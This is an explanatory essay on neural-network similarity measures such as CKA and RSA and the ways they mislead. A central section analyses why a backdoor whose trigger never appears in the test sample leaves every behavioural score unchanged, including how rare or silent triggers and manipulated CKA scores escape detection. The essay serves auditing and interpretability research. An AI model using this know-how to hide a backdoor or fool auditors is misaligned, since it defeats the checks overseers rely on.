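Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, found a similar number in real networks. They started with a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, trained on ImageNet. They made two scrambled copies by separately adding heavy random noise to every weight, and a third copy by fine-tuning the original on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. On 20 CIFAR-10 photographs, linear CKA between first layers was 0.99 for the two scrambled networks but only 0.95 for the original and its fine-tuned version, which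 should have had far more in common.

Their correction estimates how much of each similarity matrix the inputs can explain and subtracts it:

1. Calculate the similarity matrix $K^0$ of the raw inputs, using the same similarity function as for the activations.
2. For each network's matrix $K$, find the multiple of $K^0$ that comes closest to it. This is an ordinary regression through the origin, with coefficient $\hat\alpha = \sum_{i,j} K^0_{ij}K_{ij} \,/\, \sum_{i,j} (K^0_{ij})^2$.
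3. Keep the remainder, $dK = K - \hat\alpha K^0$.
4. The remainder may have negative eigenvalues, which a matrix of dot products cannot have. Set these to zero and rescale what is left.
5. Calculate CKA from the two corrected matrices.

For RSA with a rank correlation, step 4 is unnecessary. In the made-up mixture above, step 3 removes the ten shared parts and leaves two uncorrelated patterns. For the real networks, the corrected score was 0.43 for the scrambled pair and 0.72 for the original and its fine-tuned version, so the correction put the two pairs in the expected order.

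Cui and colleagues then tested whether the correction helps recognise related networks. They trained 50 ResNets from scratch on CIFAR-10 and compared each with the ImageNet network, block by block (a block is two or three layers). They counted a pair as recognised if its score was above the 95% range of scores between random networks. They made the random networks by adding noise to the ImageNet network's weights or by shuffling those weights.

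| Block | CKA, noise | Corrected CKA, noise | CKA, shuffled | Corrected CKA, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 7 and 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The correction made a large difference in the third and fourth blocks and almost none after that. Networks trained on different pictures may really have little in common in their later layers, or a single multiple of $K^0$ may be too crude a correction there. Cui and colleagues tried adding powers of the input similarity, but this improved the fit only marginally in the deeper layers.

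Subtracting the inputs' similarity may not always be right. If two layers both passed the pictures on unchanged, their outputs would be identical, but the correction would leave two matrices of zeros, from which no score can be computed. The corrected score measures only whether the networks changed the similarities among the pictures in the same way.

The same confound probably explains a result in Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*. They compared a network trained normally on CIFAR-10 with one that had memorised random labels and with an untrained one. CKA was high in the early layers in both comparisons, although the filters (the small patterns of weights that these layers apply across the image) looked very different.

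Inputs can also make networks score as similar when different features happen to go together, as the two units in the earlier example did on inputs $a$ and $d$. Klabunde and colleagues describe work by Jones and colleagues on networks that may rely on different features of a face, such as hair in one and eyes in the other. Nearly every face has both, so CKA is high. When Jones and colleagues generated pictures in which these features no longer occurred together, the similarity dropped drastically.

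The survey also describes an experiment by Dujmović and colleagues that used a more artificial feature. They trained one network on normal pictures and others on pictures with an added pixel that revealed the class. RSA scores between the normal network and the others depended on the pixel's position. A researcher who didn't know about the pixel could easily mistake the variation in scores for a difference in how the networks represent objects.

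### Symmetric inputs and a ring of four neurons

Shared inputs can make different networks look alike. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, describe how the inputs can also make equally good networks look different. Their simplest example is a layer that represents a direction, such as a compass bearing. It has four neurons, each with a preferred direction, spaced 90 degrees apart. A neuron's activation is the cosine of the angle between the input and its preferred direction, or zero if that cosine is negative:

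$$h_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\cos(x - \theta_i)), \qquad \theta_i = \varphi + 90^\circ (i-1)$$

The offset $\varphi$ rotates the whole set of preferred directions. If every bearing is equally common, there is no reason to prefer one offset to another. For any $\varphi$, a linear readout can recover the direction perfectly, provided its weights rotate by the same angle.

The similarity matrix does depend on the offset. For inputs at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and $\varphi$ between 0 and 90 degrees, it is

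$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & \rho & 0 & \rho \\ \rho & 1 & \rho & 0 \\ 0 & \rho & 1 & \rho \\ \rho & 0 & \rho & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \rho = \sin\varphi\cos\varphi$$

With no offset, each input activates one neuron and $\rho$ is 0. With an offset of 45 degrees, each input activates two neurons equally, neighbouring inputs share one of them, and $\rho$ is 0.5. Linear CKA between these two versions is 0.82, although they encode direction equally well. CKA ignores rotations of the activations, but because of the ReLU, turning the preferred directions does not rotate the activations.

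Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth point out that a finite set of inputs could mask or exaggerate the effect. Masking happens easily in the four-neuron layer, where the inputs at 0 and 180 degrees alone give the same similarity matrix for every offset. Even on all four inputs, an RSA score that correlates the off-diagonal entries is 1 for any two offsets strictly between 0 and 90 degrees, because changing $\rho$ only rescales the pattern. Matching similarity matrices on a few inputs therefore don't prove that the two codes match on the rest.

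The codes are equally good only for tasks that respect the symmetry. If a network must recognise upright pictures but treat tilted ones differently, some directions are special and the offset matters. Where the symmetry holds, though, the effect can mislead someone comparing checkpoints. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found that the random variation in ordinary training could make the neurons' preferred inputs drift, and that the similarity matrix drifted with them. They found the same phenomena in networks trained to encode images.

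### Too few inputs for too many neurons

CKA is biased upward on small samples because it sums squared covariances. Two unrelated neurons almost never have a covariance of exactly zero on a finite sample, and the squares can't cancel. More neurons add more of these chance terms. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that if two layers with $p$ and $q$ neurons are independent, and each layer's neurons are uncorrelated with variance 1, the expected sum of squared covariances over $N$ inputs is $pq/(N-1)$.

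For random data, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation that simplifies to

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \sqrt{\frac{p}{p+N+1}}\,\sqrt{\frac{q}{q+N+1}}$$

On 1,000 inputs, two unrelated layers with 10 neurons each would score about 0.01. With 1,000 neurons each they would score 0.50, and with 10,000 each, 0.91. The score approaches 1 as both layers grow, even though they are unrelated. Cui and colleagues got their 0.99 by using the uncorrected formula on only 20 photographs, so this bias may also account for some of that score. Their recognition test used the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set.

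Most of this bias comes from the diagonals of the similarity matrices, which match even if nothing else does. The debiased estimator leaves them out. Let $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ be the similarity matrices with their diagonals set to zero, let $k_i$ and $l_i$ be the sums of their $i$-th rows, and let $k$ and $l$ be the sums of all their entries. Then

$$\mathrm{HSIC}_1(K,L) = \frac{1}{N(N-3)}\left[\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}\tilde L_{ij} + \frac{k\,l}{(N-1)(N-2)} - \frac{2}{N-2}\sum_i k_i l_i\right]$$

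and debiased CKA is $\mathrm{HSIC}_1(K,L)$ divided by $\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}_1(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}_1(L,L)}$. The last two terms in the bracket do the centring. For unrelated layers the result scatters around zero. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) describes a version that works through the data in small batches, since the activations of a wide, deep network on a whole dataset may not fit in memory.

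Murphy and colleagues show how the bias can distort a real comparison. They compared recordings of people's brain activity as they looked at pictures of objects with the layers of two image classifiers. As a control, they shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the pictures. Ordinary CKA barely changed: it was slightly higher with the correct order for fMRI recordings, and there was no difference for MEG recordings. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled recordings. With the correct order, it was slightly positive for fMRI but still zero for MEG, so the apparently high similarity between the MEG recordings and the classifiers did not depend on which picture a person was looking at.

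Shuffling also works as a correction for measures that have no debiased formula. Gröger and colleagues recalculate the score many times with one network's inputs in random order. They set the original score to zero if it falls below a chosen high percentile of the shuffled scores, and otherwise rescale it so that the maximum is still 1. If the published number is the best score over all pairs of layers, they also take the best score in each shuffled run, since deeper networks have more pairs that could score highly by chance. Shi and colleagues dispute this correction's effect on CKA. Neighbour overlap between models remained significant after the correction, and it is a less biased measure to begin with. With $N$ inputs and $k$ neighbours for each, the expected overlap between unrelated layers is $k/(N-1)$ however many neurons they have, or about 1% for 10 neighbours among 1,000 inputs.

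Neither correction accounts for the similarity that comes from the inputs. After shuffling, the two networks' pictures no longer match, so the chance level excludes this similarity while the score still includes it. Two scrambled ResNets would therefore still score far above chance.

Ciernik and colleagues found that 10,000 varied images were enough to estimate linear CKA accurately for a dataset the size of ImageNet. A smaller sample may be enough for small layers, since the accuracy of the estimate depends on the number of inputs relative to the number of neurons.

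### A few displaced points

A large sample does not protect CKA from a single unusual input. Take a layer's activations on $N$ inputs, make a copy, and in the copy move the activations for one input $\hat x$ a long way in any direction. The two tables now agree on every input but one. Davari and colleagues worked out what happens to linear CKA as the distance grows without limit. For one displaced point, their formula becomes

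$$\mathrm{CKA} \to \frac{1}{N-1}\cdot\frac{\lVert \hat x\rVert^2}{\text{mean of } \lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{D}, \qquad D = \frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

where $\hat x$ and $x$ stand for the original, centred activations and the $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the principal components. $D$ is roughly the number of directions in which the activations vary substantially, and it is usually far below the number of neurons. With 10,000 inputs, a displaced point of average length and $D = 25$, the limit is 0.0005. This is an extreme case of CKA's preference for directions with high variance, since one point that is far enough away supplies nearly all the variance in the layer.

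CKA also falls when a whole group of points moves. Davari and colleagues recorded the activations of a network's last hidden layer on 10,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, then shifted the activations for one class away from the others. The shift left the boundaries between the classes intact, and a single linear classifier could label more than 90% of the pictures correctly in both versions. CKA between the two versions fell quickly to about 0 as the distance grew. Moving the activations for a single picture had the same effect, but only at a much greater distance.

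Such a shift can leave the network's output unchanged. If the next layer's weights are orthogonal to the direction of the shift, that layer's activations don't change. Davari and colleagues exploited this kind of freedom by further training a classifier with 85.9% accuracy to keep its outputs while moving the CKA scores between its layers towards a pattern they chose. They could make all the layers look alike or all look different, and accuracy stayed at 85.4% or above. They also made the table of scores resemble a Christmas tree and a goblin, at similar accuracy. In the version where all layers looked alike, they found that training had moved some of the pictures of one class far away from the rest, though the training objective didn't require this.

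Davari and colleagues say they don't mean to discredit linear CKA, and that these transformations may never arise in many applications. They worry more about models whose training is undocumented, such as pretrained models downloaded from the internet. But dominant points also occur without manipulation. Davari and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Nguyen and others, who traced the high CKA between the later layers of large networks to a few data points with similar characteristics.

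The score for two networks can therefore depend on whether the sample includes one particular input. In the example with the single displaced picture, CKA is close to 0 with the picture and exactly 1 without it.

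## Why a mechanism that stays silent on the sample leaves the score unchanged

A displaced picture can lower CKA only if it is in the sample. Likewise, a mechanism can change the score on any behavioural measure only if an input in the sample activates it. If one network has a backdoor and the sample contains no trigger, the score is the same as it would be without the backdoor. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues make this point in one sentence, as a reason to prefer measures that use only the weights. The argument behind it has two premises, and both have exceptions.

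### The argument step by step

A researcher compares a network $f$ with each of two others, $g$ and $g'$, on the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$. The network $g'$ is identical to $g$ except for one additional mechanism.

1. The score depends only on the rows that the researcher recorded. If $A$ is the table of activations from $f$ and $B$ is the table from $g$, the score is some function $S(A,B)$.
2. The mechanism changes none of these rows. On every sampled input $g'$ gives the same numbers as $g$, so its table $B'$ equals $B$.
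3. Therefore $S(A,B') = S(A,B)$.

The argument holds for any $S$, including CKA, RSA, CCA and Orthogonal Procrustes. With outputs in place of activations, it also holds for the agreement rate and the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It covers corrected scores too, because debiasing, subtracting the inputs' own similarity and shuffling use the same rows plus, at most, the raw inputs and some random numbers, none of which the mechanism affects. Calculating many scores on many layers won't detect the mechanism either if it changes no row in any of those layers.

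The score stays the same, whether it is high or low. If $f$ and $g$ have a CKA of 0.6, so do $f$ and $g'$. But a researcher who compares $g'$ with $g$ directly has two identical tables, so every reasonable measure gives its perfect score.

The size of the hidden difference does not affect the score either. Let $g(x) = x$ and $g'(x) = x + 1000\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$, and suppose the sample contains only numbers between 0 and 10. The two functions agree on the whole sample, but at 11 the first gives 11 and the second gives 1,011. Replacing the factor of 1,000 with a billion would not change any behavioural score on this sample.

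The first premise fails for methods that record more than ordinary runs. For example, He and colleagues copied activations from one run into another to find the neurons that carried an answer. Such interventions can put a network into internal states that no sampled input produces, which might switch on the mechanism. The argument then applies to the larger set of records, so a mechanism that stays silent during both the ordinary runs and the interventions goes undetected.

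### Impossible triggers and rare ones

More data can help only if the trigger lies in the support of the input distribution $P$. If it lies outside, no sample from $P$, however large, will contain it, and the averages that the scores estimate are the same with or without the mechanism: $D_P(f,g') = D_P(f,g)$, and likewise for CKA.

If the trigger is merely rare, the outcome is a matter of chance. Suppose that each input drawn from $P$ contains the trigger with probability $p$, independently of the others. One input misses it with probability $1-p$, so $n$ inputs all miss it with probability

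$$(1-p)^n$$

To have a 95% chance of catching the trigger at least once, a researcher needs $(1-p)^n \le 0.05$, or

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation holds because $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$ and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small.

| How often the trigger occurs | Chance that 10,000 inputs include it | Inputs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
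| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 3,000,000 |

A typical test set has ten thousand inputs. Ciernik and colleagues found that this is enough to estimate the CKA of image models accurately, but it is far too few to catch a trigger that appears in one in a million inputs. A system that receives a hundred million requests a day would encounter such a trigger about a hundred times daily.

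If two networks show no difference on $n$ inputs drawn independently from a distribution, then with 95% confidence they differ on at most a share $3/n$ of inputs from that distribution. For 10,000 inputs, this is 0.03%. This guarantee is useful and requires no knowledge of how the networks work.

The guarantee assumes independent draws, so 10,000 consecutive frames from one car's camera provide much less evidence than 10,000 frames from different journeys. It also applies only to inputs from $P$, while someone who planted a backdoor can supply the trigger at any time. They can also make $p$ as small as they want. If a backdoor responds to one particular string of eight lower-case letters, a tester would have to try more than 600 billion random strings of that length for a 95% chance of finding it.

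A dataset often can't show whether a trigger is impossible or only rare. MNIST has 70,000 pictures. If these were independent draws and none had a light mark in the bottom right corner, the 95% upper bound on the mark's frequency would still be about one picture in 23,000. The difference hardly matters to a tester with 10,000 pictures, who would probably miss the mark either way.

### One triggered input among a thousand

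Having the trigger in the sample may not be enough, because most scores average over all the inputs. Take 1,000 inputs and a layer with a single unit $u$ that gives $+1$ on half of them and $-1$ on the other half. In the second network, the corresponding unit $v$ gives the same values except on one triggered input, where it gives $+1$ instead of $-1$. With one unit per layer, linear CKA is the squared correlation. The units agree on 999 inputs and disagree on one, so their dot product is $999 - 1 = 998$. The list $u$ already averages zero, and centring $v$ reduces its sum of squares only from 1,000 to 999.996. So

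$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{998^2}{1000 \times 999.996} \approx 0.996$$

The result is higher than the scores for most pairs of networks that differ only in random seed, and few researchers would investigate it further.

If the unit outputs $+10$ on the triggered input, the dot product becomes $999 - 10 = 989$, the centred sum of squares rises to about 1,098.9, and CKA falls to 0.89. At $+100$, CKA falls to 0.07. As with the displaced pictures, one extreme row can outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones. By contrast, if the triggered input changes the label, the agreement rate drops only from 1 to 0.999, however large the activation is.

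Drawing more inputs makes the trigger more likely to appear, but it doesn't raise the trigger's share of the sample. If a share $p$ of inputs flips the unit from $-1$ to $+1$, linear CKA is about $1 - 4p$. For a one-in-a-million trigger and the 3 million inputs needed to observe it, CKA would be about 0.999996, which papers would round to 1. To bring CKA down to 0.5, the unit would have to output about 1,000 on the triggered inputs.

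The remedy is to look at individual inputs as well as the average. Sorting the 1,000 inputs by how much the two networks differ would put the triggered one at the top in every version of the example. This works if the networks are otherwise almost identical, like a model and a lightly fine-tuned copy. Two independently trained networks disagree on many inputs anyway, so a triggered input may not stand out.

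### A detector that computes something on every input

The second premise, that the mechanism changes none of the recorded rows, is harder to satisfy than it looks. A backdoor has to check each input for its trigger, and the check is itself a computation. Consider a mechanism in two stages:

$$s(x) = w \cdot x, \qquad g'(x) = g(x) + c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s(x) - \theta)$$

The detector neuron $s$ measures how closely the input resembles the trigger, and its value varies from input to input, even among ordinary ones. The next neuron passes on only the amount by which $s$ exceeds the threshold $\theta$, and $c$ sets how strongly this amount changes the output.

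As long as $s$ stays below $\theta$ on the whole sample, the outputs of $g$ and $g'$ are identical, so output measures cannot reveal the mechanism. But if the researcher records the layer that contains $s$, the table for $g'$ has an extra column of varying numbers, so the second premise is false for that layer.

How much this changes the score depends on how strongly the detector varies. Suppose that the layer in $g$ has 100 uncorrelated neurons with variance 1, and that $g'$ has the same neurons plus a detector that is uncorrelated with them and has variance $\sigma^2$. Linear CKA between the two layers is then

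$$\mathrm{CKA} = \sqrt{\frac{100}{100 + \sigma^4}}$$

With $\sigma^2 = 10$ this is 0.71, which would be hard to overlook when comparing a model with its copy. With $\sigma^2 = 1$ it is 0.995, and with $\sigma^2 = 0.01$ it differs from 1 only in the seventh decimal place. A lower score also doesn't show what the extra neuron does, because a harmless neuron with the same variance would lower the score by the same amount.

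Small changes in the design can make the detector silent again. If one neuron both measures the resemblance and applies the threshold, as in $\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x - \theta)$, its recorded activation is zero on every ordinary input. A column of zeros adds nothing to the similarity matrix, so the score stays the same. A researcher who recorded the value before the ReLU would see it vary. The detector in Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign network seems to have been silent on ordinary images, since its neurons were active only when the trigger was in the picture. A detector can also read a combination of neurons that the honest network already has, which leaves their layer unchanged.

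The argument applies strictly only to mechanisms that change none of the recorded numbers, which is a stronger condition than having no effect on the network's answers. Mechanisms in real networks rarely meet it. Many language models use smooth functions such as GELU instead of ReLU, and these are almost never exactly zero. For an input of $-4$, GELU gives about $-0.0001$. Planting a backdoor through training also usually shifts other weights, so the activations on ordinary inputs may change slightly. In the house-number classifier of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues, for instance, output similarity on clean photographs changed by a very small but nonzero amount after the backdoor was planted.

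### A limit on all empirical knowledge?

Nobody can learn about untested cases from tests of anything, whether a neural network, a bridge or a medicine. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how this limit affected research on the eye. Early studies of the retina used simple stimuli such as bars and grids. Later work with more natural scenes found retinal neurons that respond only when an object moves differently from its background, which no number of experiments with bars and grids could have shown.

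The objection is right that leaving out untested inputs doesn't make a behavioural score wrong or useless. A CKA of 0.95 on ImageNet photographs describes how similar the networks are on those photographs, and it becomes misleading when someone reports it as their similarity in general.

This limit is more serious for networks than for bridges. An engineer who has loaded a bridge with 40 tonnes has good physical reasons to expect that it will hold 41. We have no comparable reason to expect a classifier to treat a digit the same way with and without one bright pixel in the corner. A backdoor's author also chooses the weak point so that the standard test will miss it, which bridge designers don't usually do. Statistical inference from a sample to a population doesn't protect against someone who picks inputs from outside that population.

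A network is also easier to inspect than a retina in one respect, because its owner can read every weight. People may therefore be able to learn more about a network than its behaviour on a sample shows, but whether they can use the weights to draw conclusions about all inputs depends on the kind of network.

### Whether agreement on the data carries over

A more practical objection is that silent differences are possible but unusual. Networks with the same design and training data should reach much the same solution, so if they agree on a large sample, they will probably agree elsewhere too.

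McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, tested this by fine-tuning 100 copies of BERT, a 2018 language model, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. All copies started from the same pretrained weights and saw the same training examples. Only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT varied.

On new examples from the same collection, called MNLI, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Two models chose the same label for an example 93.1% of the time on average. Of the 9,815 examples, there were 6,526 that every model got right and 526 that every model got wrong.

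The researchers then tested the models on HANS, which is designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows from another if it uses the same words. This gives the wrong answer when subject and object change places, since "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". The 100 models scored between 0% and 66.2% on such swaps, with an average of 19%, while guessing would score 50%. HANS allows only two answers, so the model that scored 0% disagreed with the best model on 66.2% of the swaps, although a typical pair disagreed on only 6.9% of MNLI.

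McCoy and colleagues attribute the spread to training having many equally good solutions. If the word-overlap shortcut seldom gives wrong answers on ordinary examples, then whether a model relies on it can depend on something as arbitrary as the order of the training examples. The test sentences use structures that are rare in MNLI's training text, but they are not strictly outside its support, since anyone might write about doctors and lawyers.

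The results also support part of the objection. Performance was reasonably consistent in five of HANS's six main categories and varied widely in the sixth, where one sentence rearranges words from the other. Even there, the models agreed about passives, with none scoring above 4% on pairs such as "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers". The models' agreement on MNLI did carry over to many unusual sentences, but their MNLI scores didn't indicate which ones.

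The models' differences were partly visible in their MNLI labels. A disagreement rate of 6.9% means that a typical pair labelled about 680 of the examples differently. Anyone looking for a hidden mechanism by examining individual disagreements would have to find it among these examples.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Developers often treat such models as interchangeable, although equal scores on held-out data don't show whether the models behave alike outside that domain.

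*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) reports that a team of researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, that differed only in their random seed. All 50 were practically equally accurate on ImageNet. On some tests using blurred, pixelated or otherwise corrupted versions of the photographs, their accuracy varied by orders of magnitude more than it did on the clean ones. A copy that did well on one corruption did not necessarily do well on another. Larger image models, pretrained on about 300 million pictures, showed a similar pattern when only the fine-tuning seed changed.

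The same happened in systems meant as forerunners of medical tools. Models for detecting eye disease varied more on images from a camera type absent from their training data than the standard test suggested. Models for recognising skin conditions had stable overall accuracy, but their accuracy within groups of patients with different skin types varied with the seed. The test data for the skin models already contained the inputs that revealed this difference, but the overall average hid it, much as CKA hid the single triggered input.

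Some changes of distribution separate networks less than HANS does. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained 1,000 copies of a smaller ResNet on ImageNet and estimated how much their true accuracy varied, after removing the noise from the finite test set. The standard deviation was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same kinds of object. The variation on drawings is more than seven times as large, but still small. Among 50 copies, we would expect the best and the worst to differ by about one percentage point on the drawings.

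Networks that are equally accurate on a distribution can still make different mistakes on it. Jordan also trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that whether a network got one picture wrong had almost no bearing on whether it got another wrong. For one pair of pictures, 36.2% of the networks recognised the first, 60.7% the second and 21.8% both, which is nearly the share expected if the two results were independent.

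These studies answer the objection for networks that nobody tampered with, though most of them compare accuracy, which is a cruder measure than CKA. They show that agreement on ordinary data is some evidence of agreement elsewhere, but can be a very poor guide for particular kinds of input. The objection is even weaker for a network with a deliberate backdoor, because the attacker trained it to agree with a clean network on ordinary inputs and differ on triggered ones.

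### Simplified models that match for the wrong reason

The same problem arises when interpretability researchers replace part of a network with something simpler and check the replacement on a sample. Many replacements are fitted to data from the same distribution as the sample, so a good match there partly results from the fitting.

Friedman and colleagues measured how well such matches hold on new kinds of input. They trained small Transformers to predict which type of bracket to close next in sequences with 20 bracket types, nested at most 10 deep. The original models were nearly perfect on new bracket patterns and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

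Friedman and colleagues then simplified the attention head in the second layer. An attention head selects which positions to take information from by comparing a list of numbers for the current position, the query, with a list for each available position, the key. They recorded keys and queries on 1,000 training sequences and kept only the directions in which these varied most. On new sequences with familiar bracket patterns, a version with four of the original 32 dimensions made nearly the same predictions as the full model. On unfamiliar patterns, which the full model handled almost perfectly, the simplified version often gave different answers.

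The strongest directions seem to have carried coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth. That was enough for familiar sequences, but the full model also used finer distinctions to handle new ones. These finer distinctions did vary on the sample, so they weren't strictly silent, but they carried little variance and had almost no effect on the predictions there. Fitting the simplification to a wider range of sequences might help. However, Friedman and colleagues note that it could still lose features that matter for new inputs but account for little variance, as the hard features did in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments.

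Another simplification, which used no data, made the head take all its information from the single highest-scoring position, whereas the original spread its attention slightly. This version matched the original on every test except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. Someone who studied it instead of the original would have overestimated how well the original handles deeper nesting, while the low-dimensional version would have led them to underestimate how well it handles new patterns. So you can't tell from a good match on familiar inputs whether a simplified model will do better or worse than the original on unfamiliar ones.

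The gap also appeared in larger models trained to predict the next character of Java functions. Simplified versions matched the original models better on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gaps were largest when a model had to repeat a name from earlier in the function. Simplifying one head that seemed to do this copying reduced agreement with the original to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages. Java functions with deeper nesting showed no visible gap, perhaps because human programmers leave other clues to which bracket comes next. All these models were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time, so it is uncertain how large the gaps would be in a full-sized language model.

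The transcoder in Olah's absolute-value example matched activations using a different algorithm. The neuron that memorised the repeated list, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, made this contribution to the output:

$$y \mathrel{+}= p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

The transcoder memorised $p$ because its training penalised active neurons. The faithful solution uses three neurons for $p$, one for each 1 in the list, while the memorised solution uses only one. Olah found that the transcoder memorised a list only if the data repeated it and the training penalised active neurons, and that the product of these two factors determined how much it memorised.

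If $\lambda = 1$, $b = 2$ and the other neurons contribute nothing in this direction, then for $x = p$ the neuron's input is $3 - 2 = 1$ and the first three outputs are $(1,1,1)$, which is correct. For $x = 2p$ they are $(4,4,4)$, but the absolute values are $(2,2,2)$. For $x = \tfrac{1}{2}p$ they are all zero, but each should be a half. Apart from $p$ itself, the training data consisted of zeros and random numbers between $-1$ and $1$, so it could not have contained $2p$ and almost certainly didn't contain $\tfrac{1}{2}p$.

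Olah suggests comparing slopes as well as values. The Jacobian of a layer is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. At $p$, the absolute-value network's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because each output depends only on the corresponding input. The memorising neuron's Jacobian has ones in all nine entries for the first three inputs and outputs, because each of these outputs depends on all three inputs. When Olah added a penalty for differences between the two Jacobians, the memorising neuron disappeared, though some of the remaining neurons were still slightly off. He doesn't present this as a complete solution, because a transcoder could learn to manipulate its slopes, and a perfect match may not be desirable in a network that spreads its features over many shared neurons.

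Matching slopes extends the comparison from the sampled inputs to the inputs immediately around them. This exposes a wrong algorithm that is active on the sample, like the memorising neuron. It misses a ReLU that is off on the sample, because the ReLU's slope is zero there as well as its value. In the earlier example with $g(x) = x$ and $g'(x) = x + 1000\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$, both functions have a slope of 1 at every $x$ below 10.

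## When ordinary inputs do reveal differences that show elsewhere

A mechanism that changes none of the recorded activations can't affect an activation measure, but training rarely produces such a mechanism. Two networks that behave differently on unusual inputs often have slightly different activations on ordinary ones too, so activation measures can sometimes register an out-of-distribution difference.

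Ordinary inputs can reveal a difference that shows elsewhere when a trigger detector varies on every input or when weights shifted during training. The difference on ordinary inputs and the one elsewhere may also have a common cause. For example, McCoy and colleagues trained their BERT models on examples in different orders, which could have affected both how a model represents ordinary sentences and whether it relies on the word-overlap shortcut.

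### Which measures notice a change that matters

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, wanted activation measures to respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) but not to other changes (specificity). They tested linear CKA, Orthogonal Procrustes on rescaled activations, and three scores based on canonical correlation, of which PWCCA did best.

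The specificity test used five pairs of BERT models that differed only in their random pretraining seed. Such models should have much the same abilities, so a layer should be closer to its counterpart in the other model than to distant layers of its own. PWCCA failed this test, since the distance it gave between the two models' seventh layers was greater than that between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. Under CKA, the seventh layer was closer to its counterpart than to layers 4 and 10 of its own model, while Procrustes could only separate layers that were four or five apart.

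To test sensitivity, Ding and colleagues deleted the principal components of a BERT layer one after another, starting with the smallest. They compared what remained with the original layer, and also trained a probe on it. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a layer's activations as input, and this one had to decide whether a film review was positive. They called the change detectable once the dissimilarity exceeded that between two models with different seeds. These are the results for the last layer, where the probe started at 80% and guessing would give 50%:

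| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

The layer has 768 neurons, so the damage showed up in CKA only when about 23 components were left. By then the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

Ding and colleagues trace this to CKA's weighting of directions by their variance. Suppose two layers have the same two patterns of activity, with strengths (singular values) of 10 and 1 in one layer and 10 and 0.01 in the other. Linear CKA is 0.99995, where a perfect score is 1. The squared Procrustes distance, which can be at most 2 after rescaling, is 0.0097. Scores based on canonical correlation are unaffected by this difference because they ignore any stretching.

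### Predicting accuracy on unusual sentences

These two tests rest on intuitions about which changes are important. Ding and colleagues therefore added benchmarks that use measured accuracy as the standard:

1. Collect networks, or layers of networks, that differ in some way, such as their random seed.
2. Measure an accuracy $f$ for each of them.
3. Take the one with the highest accuracy as the reference, $A$.
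4. For each of the others, $B$, calculate the accuracy gap $|f(A) - f(B)|$ and the dissimilarity $d(A,B)$.
5. Calculate the rank correlation between the gaps and the dissimilarities.

The table gives Spearman correlations, averaged over layers when the benchmark treats each layer separately. A correlation of 1 would mean that the less a network's activations resemble the reference's, the further its accuracy falls below the reference's. Ding and colleagues don't expect values close to 1, since a good measure should also respond to differences that don't affect this accuracy.

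| What varied | Accuracy to be predicted | Procrustes | Linear CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | probe on question–answer pairs | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted components | probe on film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | HANS, word-overlap sentences | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seed | antonym test | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
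| Pretraining and fine-tuning seed | numerical test | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
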